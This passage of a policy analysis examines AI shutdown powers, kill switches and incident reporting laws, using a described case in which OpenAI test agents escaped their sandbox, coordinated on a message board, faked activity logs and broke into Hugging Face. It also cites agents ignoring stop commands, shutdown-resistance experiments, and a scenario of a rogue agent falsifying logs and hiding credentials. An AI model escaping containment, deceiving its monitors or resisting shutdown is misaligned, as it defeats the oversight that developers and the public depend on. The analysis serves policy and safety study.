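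Nobody outside the government can say for certain whether officials were worried about hackers, angry with Anthropic or both. This uncertainty is the best argument against a shutdown power without a published standard, because a court or a legislator has nothing to compare the decision with. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier ask who should order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it is justified. In June, one cabinet secretary ordered a shutdown that targeted foreigners but cut off the models for everyone, and his letter did not explain why.

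The order had much the same effect abroad that Castro had predicted for chips. Two days later, Kohli (2026) argued on an Indian news site, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that countries need their own AI. The law firm HSF Kramer advised businesses to plan for suddenly losing access to American models. Christakis (2026) replied in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, but a company in Paris that lost its main software on a Friday night would still want a supplier its own government could protect.

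Anthropic drew a different lesson and still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was fair, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write proper standards.

A statute would not necessarily bring in a judge any sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, this 18-day order would have ended before any judge could examine the evidence. But the Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and on the public evidence, a method of finding minor vulnerabilities would not have met that test.

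### The British amendment

A British proposal had stronger protections in some respects. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) came from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from several parties. It would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running there. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

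The minister would have had to give Parliament reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate. On the June timetable, the explanation would have been due by 19 June, while Fable was still off. If the government enforced a shutdown itself, for instance by closing a building, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action and award compensation. Data centres would have had to practise receiving and carrying out an order, and to report on what went wrong before restarting.

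Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords with an amendment to the same bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The campaign group ControlAI backed both men. The government rejected the calls in September. The headline of Hale's report on the refusal quotes a blunt version of the rivalry objection, that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

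This fits what a minister had said in January in response to a call in the Lords for an international ban on building superintelligence. The minister said Britain would be safest if it led the world in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

### Rivals without a switch

The rivalry objection is that a switch restrains only the country that has it. If American officials turn off an American model, customers can move to a Chinese one, and the American company loses the revenue it needs to stay ahead. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the June order hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*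 (2026) that a government also can't recall a model whose weights are already public, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

The strength of this objection depends on the danger. If the fear is that criminals will use a model to find software flaws, turning it off helps only while nothing else can find them. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could do so in June, so turning off another model would not have helped.

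The objection is much weaker if a particular model has escaped its developer's control, because shutting that model down removes the danger whatever a rival is building. A British minister could have used the last-resort powers to stop a system in a British data centre from attacking the electricity grid, and American superintelligence would have been irrelevant. The amendment proposed an emergency stop. The refusal would make more sense as an answer to a long national pause, during which a country could lose its place in the industry.

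Graylin and Rosenwasser don't oppose domestic rules either. They think the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European countries do.

### False confidence

A switch might also make people feel safer than they are. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Legislators facing that much worry could pass a kill-switch law, say they had dealt with the problem and neglect duller measures such as security standards.

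ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem* makes a version of this argument about Britain, whose companies rely heavily on foreign technology. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal but warned of obstacles to making it work. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes the scenario that worries supporters, in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people in charge. A switch that needed one of those passwords would then be useless, even if the company had certified every year that it had a switch.

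Regular drills are the best reply to the concern about false confidence, and Sobel's amendment would have required them. Drills would not prove that a switch could stop an AI that was resisting, but they would catch ordinary faults like the one in OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September. False confidence is a reason to test a switch and keep other safeguards, but it isn't much of a reason to go without a switch.

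### Objections to a switch that acts by default

The objections based on rivalry and false confidence are equally strong against a switch that someone must activate and one that activates unless someone renews it. The other objections are stronger against the second kind.

An attacker can set off a dead man's switch just by stopping the renewals from arriving, perhaps by cutting a cable or flooding the licensing server with traffic, whereas misusing an ordinary kill switch requires sending a command that the system accepts as genuine. Petrie's several-day licences would force the attacker to keep blocking renewals for days. A stolen signing key could be used to keep chips running but not to turn them off.

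Foreign buyers would also depend more on the government that licenses their chips. Disconnecting a chip from the internet can defeat a remote off-switch but not a licence to run, so the government would keep the power to stop the chips of every lawful customer, as well as those of smugglers, for as long as the chips lasted.

A compulsory switch would make it easier for officials to hide abuse. Lutnick had to sign a letter. Bloomberg published it, House members questioned it, and a customer challenged it in court. If Anthropic had needed a new permission every month, an official could have just left the application unanswered. A law could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons for a refusal, extending the permission when the regulator is late, or leaving renewals to independent auditors.

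Requiring permission in advance also raises a free-speech problem in the United States, where courts are especially hostile to laws that require a licence to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections anyway. The problem is greatest for a company that wants to publish its weights. A timer on a training cluster would probably be easier to defend, because it restricts what a computer does rather than what anyone publishes.

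Most of these extra objections depend on a government controlling the renewals. A law could require each frontier developer to install a dead man's switch that its own staff renewed, with outside inspectors checking that it worked. Officials then couldn't withhold renewal, and customers abroad would depend on the same company as before. Such a switch couldn't restrain a determined company, but it would still cover cases where nobody in the control room responds.

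## Do reports reach the authorities in time, and do they say enough?

The case for reporting depends on the authorities learning of a dangerous event while they can still act, and learning enough to know what to do. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test of this so far, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published dated accounts of it.

### The break-in and the warnings before it

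OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a commercial product, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. Agents running on these models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities.

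Some of the tasks were impossible as set. The agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took control of part of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board where they could share discoveries, and that about 700 joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their 17,600 actions failed, but enough succeeded to give them that control.

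OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several warnings. In late May, agents reached the internet during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a security test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, tightened its settings and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

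The report adds that the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize at the time that the agents were communicating with one another, or understand why it mattered. Some OpenAI staff had seen the evidence weeks before anyone senior understood it. A reporting duty that starts when "the company" discovers an incident has to account for this delay.

### Who learned of it, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
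|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds the compromised server and tells the maker of its software about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to more unusual activity on its network |
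| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that the state's law did not require a report |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly one day after connecting its models to the Hugging Face breach, so a legal deadline would hardly have sped up the disclosure. Nearly all the delay came before OpenAI made that connection. Paganini (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, writes that OpenAI realised what had happened only after somebody had alerted the FBI and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the incident as likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

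In the days after Hugging Face's announcement, each company knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal server, but not that they had attacked anyone else. When the companies shared their findings on 20 July, stolen credentials that OpenAI had found matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced. The name of an OpenAI server had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. An agency that had received reports from both companies might have connected the two incidents several days sooner.

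It is not clear what OpenAI told the authorities. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the statement as reported includes no names or dates.

### What the public accounts left out

The first account of an incident is usually incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the stronger model "pre-release", and explained a week later that it was a research prototype. The update also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. Before that update, AI executives demanded more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating (Fortune (2026)).

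The EU's Code of Practice allows for this by requiring follow-up reports. California's form requires so little that OpenAI's blog post of 21 July would have satisfied it if the company had added the date and its reason for thinking that the incident qualified.

The outside investigation went much deeper, though within limits that OpenAI set. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

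But they covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and everything OpenAI did after the attack. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode praised their work but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. A regulator would particularly want to know why the tests carried on after 27 June, and the only account of that is OpenAI's own. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

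### The break-in under each law

The deadlines in the table below run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. Those under New York's law and the three House bills are the deadlines that would have applied if the measures had been in force.

| | Did it have to be reported? | Deadline if so | What is arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state | 4 August | Whether the agents' deception of OpenAI showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
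| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | 23 July | The same point |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July | Whether the breach was serious, and whether tests on research models count |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | 27 July | Whether the Commerce Department would have listed the models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | 4 August | Whether the exclusion for testing applies |
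| FRONTIER Act | Probably | 23 July | What "loss of control" means |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The break-in might seem to qualify, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

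The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only a test meant to provoke the deception, so it doesn't settle the matter, as KQED's article suggests it does. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to deceive OpenAI. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a harder condition to meet, because stealing the answers to a test falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But agents that can break into another company's servers without human help could presumably do much worse with a different goal, so the state's reading, though defensible, isn't the only possible one.

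The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered this one.

New York's law would probably have given the same result, since it copies California's definition, and so would Illinois's.

In Europe, OpenAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models used for research before they reach the market. That argument is stronger for the prototype, which did most of the damage, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents using Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server and read protected data. OpenAI could still reply that a version of Sol with its safeguards removed was a research model too. Even if OpenAI had missed the 25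 July deadline, the Commission could not enforce the reporting duty until 2 August.

The prototype also fits LawAI's worry about "unknown unknowns". The AI Office might have known from the threshold notice that the prototype existed, but OpenAI had no plans to sell it and so would never have had to send the office a Model Report.

Two of the House bills would have done better than the state laws because they don't require an injury. The AI Incident Reporting Act explicitly covers unauthorised access to other systems, which is exactly what the break-in was, but it applies only to models that the Commerce Department has listed. The department would have had to list an unreleased prototype that it might not have known about. The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control but doesn't define it. A model that leaves its sandbox and attacks another company would meet almost any definition, though the developer's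 lawyers might argue that the model was still pursuing the goal it had been given.

### Tests that leak

Legislators have a good reason to exempt tests from reporting. A developer may run thousands of tests in which a model lies or breaks into a dummy server, and an agency that received a report on each one would soon stop reading them. The exemption becomes a problem when a test affects someone who isn't part of it.

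The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing from its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario". OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test, and Hugging Face could respond that it never agreed to take part. The bill has a separate category for systems that hide an action from a monitoring mechanism, so the faked logs might make the event reportable despite the exclusion. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a prototype that OpenAI never offered to customers.

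Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a company might likewise argue that conduct during a test doesn't count. The argument would be weak for the break-in but stronger for the earlier warnings, which mostly concerned OpenAI's own network. Those warnings matter more, because by 20 July the attack had been over for a week and a report on it could help only with future attacks.

If the bill had been in force and had covered the warnings, OpenAI would have had seven days to report once it had enough evidence for a reasonable belief. If it had that evidence on 27 June, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the agents got into Hugging Face. If the seven days began only on 5 July, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, counted from 5 July, would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet.

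An official who received such a report might not have acted on it, since OpenAI's own responders, who knew the system far better, had looked at the same evidence and let the tests continue. But the official would not have been under pressure to finish the tests, and could have asked why agents were leaving each other messages.

A better exclusion would apply only while a model stays inside its test environment and does the kind of thing the test was designed to provoke. It would exempt a break-in on a dummy server but not a takeover of the company's real server.

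On 21 August OpenAI proposed a different change, asking California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal clearly fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits the events of 5 July much less well because the server the agents took over belonged to OpenAI. If the duty to report had the same scope as the proposed duty to monitor, the state might still not have heard about the problem until another company became a victim.

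### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general had no incident report to rely on, so they used their general powers. A group of them wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then sued the company on 16 November.

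The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that experimental models were tested under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's view that "far more is required".

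OpenAI says it has been transparent. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company points to its technical report, the independent report and its notices to affected organisations. It also complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement.

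These are allegations that no court has ruled on. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that took over a server might each count as one loss of control. Even so, if the figure is right, it is the best evidence yet that existing reporting duties miss most of what a regulator would want to know. The state got the number by investigating after a break-in that had already made headlines.

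The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and the exchange with Hugging Face the next day revealed the connection. Logs and emails should show which account is right, if the case gets far enough for them to be disclosed.

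Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a court order, restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count each misled customer as a violation, and the total could be enormous.

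### How many reports companies have filed

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. California's first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack.

Legislators don't seem to know much more. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. Her committee later listed a hearing for 27 October to review the law's results (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes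 of 2025*).

A low count in January would be hard to interpret by itself. Companies may have had few serious incidents, or they may have had many and reported few. The 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint suggest a third explanation, that companies have many incidents the law doesn't require them to report.

### Air accidents and the Cyber Safety Review Board

American aviation gives reporting, investigation and punishment to different agencies. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's licence, but it generally can't use these reports to do so unless they concern an accident or a crime. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it can't punish anyone.

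In the OpenAI case, Bonta's office had the subpoenas but was also preparing to sue, so the company's lawyers had a strong reason to hand over as little as possible. METR's investigators were no threat to OpenAI, but they could see only what it agreed to show them. An AI equivalent of the safety board could have demanded the logs from May without OpenAI's consent. A confidential channel might also have led one of the responders who found the message board in June to file a report.

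An AI safety board would depend more on reports than the aviation board does, because an airline can't hide a crash. A model can escape from a test without anyone outside the company noticing, and sometimes without anyone inside noticing. The board would therefore also need the power to look for incidents that nobody had reported.

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry, to investigate major hacks. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach in which Chinese hackers read the emails of senior American officials. But the board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. It also had no basis in statute, so the Trump administration could dissolve it in January 2025 by dismissing its members, who were then reviewing Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. If it had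 survived, it would have been an obvious choice to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

None of the three House bills would create a permanent investigator separate from the officials who enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers come closest, but the companies they inspect would hire them.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from incidents that companies did not report. An auditor could take a random sample of 200 entries from a developer's security records and check each against the law's definition of a reportable incident. If ten met the definition and the company had reported only four, the problem would be compliance, and heavier penalties might help. If none met the definition but ten described models escaping their test environments, the definition would be too narrow. Illinois's audits will not directly check for unreported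 incidents.

California's January summary will be a weaker test but will come much sooner. If it shows no incidents for a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed breakouts, the legislature will have good grounds for widening the definition of an incident. If it shows a dozen incidents that had not been made public, the law is working better than its critics think.

To check whether reports contain the right information, somebody has to investigate an incident independently and compare the findings with what the company filed, because counts and audits can't show this. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take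 weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Either would probably come too late to help an official decide whether to stop a model that was still outside the developer's control.

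## Would a shutdown reach the system?

A prompt and complete report achieves little if nobody can stop the model it describes. Whether an official orders a shutdown or a timer runs out, some mechanism has to cut the model off. Vermeer calls a local cut-off trivial, which is surely right for one computer in one room. But Axios points out that the most capable systems run across many computers. A company can turn off individual servers, but no single switch turns off the whole system.

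### Five ways to cut a model off

| What to cut | Who controls it | How fast it works | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Anthropic had 90 minutes in June 2026 | Internal use, and agents with logins nobody knows about |
| The running model | Whoever hosts that copy | Up to 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs | Copies on other companies' computers |
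| The chips | The data centre's operator, plus a licensing authority if the chips need licences | Probably minutes by hand; up to days for a licence to run out | Chips elsewhere, or chips without the lock |
| The network | The operator on site; many separate carriers outside | Probably minutes on site; much longer if officials have to compel the carriers | The model, which still runs inside the building |
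| The building's power | The operator on site; the utility outside | No quick lawful route from outside | Anything on backup generators |

A developer cuts off users by cancelling the passwords and access keys they log in with. But it can't cancel keys that an agent has collected without its knowledge. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, reports that agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

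The table leaves out telling the model to stop because that requires the model's cooperation. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent started mass-deleting the email of its user, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave. She told it to stop several times without effect, then cut it off another way. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that some models have also interfered with shutdown mechanisms in experiments.

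A developer can quickly stop a running model if it hosts the model and wants to stop it. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code. Its Control Room system now covers all its frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own tools for taking a model down.

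Cutting the network isolates a model without stopping it, which may be enough if the danger is an attack on somebody else's computers. An operator can unplug the building's cables. If the operator refuses, officials must turn to the companies that carry its traffic. Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed path could defeat the effort, and they consider the legal powers officials would use ill-suited, untested or both.

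### The Brown University scenario

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps, from monitoring to disconnection from the electricity grid. Disconnection comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise. Officials would need it only if everything else had failed. This could happen because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the AI had turned the company's own monitoring and credentials against it, or because people did not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable AI could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent.

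The paper sets aside a threat to civilisation, because officials might then quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Its scenario is a moderately capable system running on machines that somebody could identify:

- A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier developer's closed model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many firms rent space for computers.
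- The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.
- Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access.
- It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.
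- It gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that American officials, federal or state, have no quick and lawful way to cut power to a rogue AI agent. Electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to ask a court to order a shutdown, and the agent might copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

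Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power. These include difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent might also be using computers outside American jurisdiction.

The Brown scenario deliberately rules out the easiest remedy, which is to have the developer shut the system down. In June, a letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models that ran on servers under its control. The developer in the scenario could receive the same letter but would not control the servers that needed to be shut down. The colocation operator could still disconnect them, and might well do so if the police showed it convincing evidence, but it would be breaking a contract with a paying customer whose records looked normal. A law protecting operators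 who comply in good faith with an emergency request would remove one reason to wait for a court.

The paper judges current policy proposals insufficient because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is mostly fair to the House bills. A FRONTIER Act order would normally extend to modified copies of a model, so it might cover the fine-tuned agent, but officials would still have to find the machines and get somebody to turn them off. The AI Kill Switch Act goes further by requiring companies to build a way to shut a system down, but a mid-sized firm would probably earn too little from the agent for the bill to apply. Sobel's British amendment came closer to what the paper calls for, because it applied to data centres directly and required them to practise for a shutdown.

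### What happens when the grid goes off

American officials have some power to take data centres off the grid, but only to protect the grid. Spotlight PA (2026) reported during a July heatwave that the Energy Department had issued six emergency authorisations since May for PJM Interconnection, a large grid operator, and a similar one for the Southwest Power Pool. These let the operators switch data centres to their own backup generators. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October order gave a distributor the same power over its largest customers. A Texas law, described in The Spokesman-Review, also allows data centres' supply to be cut in an emergency. Its co-author wanted to prevent a repeat of a winter storm in which more than 200 Texans died after losing electricity.

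A court might not let officials use these powers against a dangerous AI, because the powers are meant for electricity shortages. The larger problem is that under the federal orders, the data centre would switch to another source of power and keep running, so a model running inside would be unaffected.

Backup generators are an obstacle to a shutdown because they reliably keep data centres running when grid power is lost. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which this happened. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the country, has had several such cases. In February 2025, about 40 of its data centres abruptly switched to backup generators after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). That summer, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days (Gottlieb, *Data Centers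 and Outages*), during which a dangerous agent could have kept working.

Some new data centres may not need the grid. Haq's *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (2026) reports that by October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres. Many may never be built. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a risk analysis firm that tracks 12 projects relying mainly on on-site power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. It also describes a small off-grid data centre in Virginia that ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July. Anyone trying to cut that site's power from outside would have had to stop both the gas and the diesel.

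Backup generators affect where a company should install a dead man's switch. If the timer cut only the cable from the grid, the generators would start. The timer has to sit between the generators and the computers, where it cuts off both sources. That part of the building belongs to the operator, so a switch there needs either the operator's agreement or a law that requires it. Licences built into the chips would avoid the problem, because a chip without a valid licence stops even if it has power.

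### How quickly a model can be copied

A switch can shut down only the machines it controls, so it cannot stop a copy of the weights from running on any other machine. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. As Colgan and colleagues note, the places that could run a stolen model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those that could have trained it.

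The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which would just fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send the whole file in about 13 minutes. If somebody noticed the transfer immediately, Control Room's 35 seconds would be fast enough to interrupt it with less than a twentieth of the file sent, but a court order would come much too late.

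If the data centre limited all outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the same transfer would take about 22 hours. If copying began just after the engineers last renewed a six-hour timer, the timer would cut the model off when about a quarter of the file had left, which isn't enough for a working model. The limit would be inconvenient for a site that had to serve customers, but a training cluster has little reason to send out so much data. A thief could still compress the weights or carry out a disk by hand, so the limit works only alongside ordinary physical and computer security.

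*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats securing model weights as part of the same problem. Its research questions for a global "Off Switch" include how developers can secure their weights and how, after a halt, governments can monitor the computers they know about. A halt would achieve little if thieves already had the best models and governments couldn't tell who was running them.

Open-weight models are the extreme case, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can stop hosting the model, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer who misuses the model, and licensed chips could be made to stop running altogether, but each of these measures affects only the hardware it covers. A single decision can control every copy only before release, so open-weight models have to be tested more thoroughly.

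### Which models a switch could stop

| Where the model is | What could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In training or internal use at its developer | Any of the five cuts, including a dead man's switch | Staff who trust false logs and keep renewing |
| On sale, but only on servers the developer controls | Cutting off users or stopping the model | Customers may depend on it |
| Licensed to another firm, as in the Brown scenario | That firm, the data centre's operator or a court | Delay, and finding the right machines |
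| Stolen and running at a known site | Police, or an expired licence if the chips need one | The site may be abroad |
| Published as open weights | Each host separately | Nobody has a list of the copies |
| Copying itself across the internet | Nothing reliable | The model may move faster than the search |

A switch is therefore most useful in the first two cases, which cover most frontier models in their early months. That is a good reason to build one, even though it wouldn't stop a model that had already escaped. The Hugging Face break-in belongs mostly in the first row. The agents attacked another company's systems, but their models were still running on OpenAI's servers, so shutting the models down there would have ended the attack unless the agents had left other programs behind.

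Colgan and colleagues acknowledge the limit in the last row. They write that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown.

The remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that a government might in principle use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. The government could set off a nuclear explosion far above the ground to create a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area, shut down the global internet, or use a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and emergency services, so no government would want to try either unless the alternative were catastrophic.

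### When other people depend on the model

Even a switch that works may be too dangerous to use. After a shutdown, a hospital that uses an AI model to sort scans by urgency would have to go back to reading them in order of arrival. A bank that relies on a model to catch fraud would have to hold payments or let them through unchecked. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that an attack on AI data centres, or an unstable grid, could cause cascading disruption in other critical infrastructure. A deliberate shutdown could cause the same disruption if nobody had planned for it.

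The government may be one of the customers that can't do without a model. In June 2026 it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over unpermitted gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Morales (2026) reports in *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* that the Justice Department said the Grok model running there supports "mission-critical operations". DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security, and that the case revealed the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. If Grok later had to be shut down, the officials with the power to order the shutdown would face pressure from colleagues who needed the model to keep running.

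The usual remedy is to fall back to an earlier model, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider that option. Anthropic's June shutdown was an unplanned test of this fallback, because customers lost the newest model but could still use the older ones.

Whether customers can fall back on an older model depends on what is shut down. If the developer stops only the running model, the same chips can load the older one. If officials cut the building's power, or the chips lose their licences, the older model can't run there either, and customers need computers elsewhere. Those may be hard to find, since demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, according to the American Security Project. Stopping the model in software first and keeping the power cut in reserve may therefore be better for both a hospital and an investigator.

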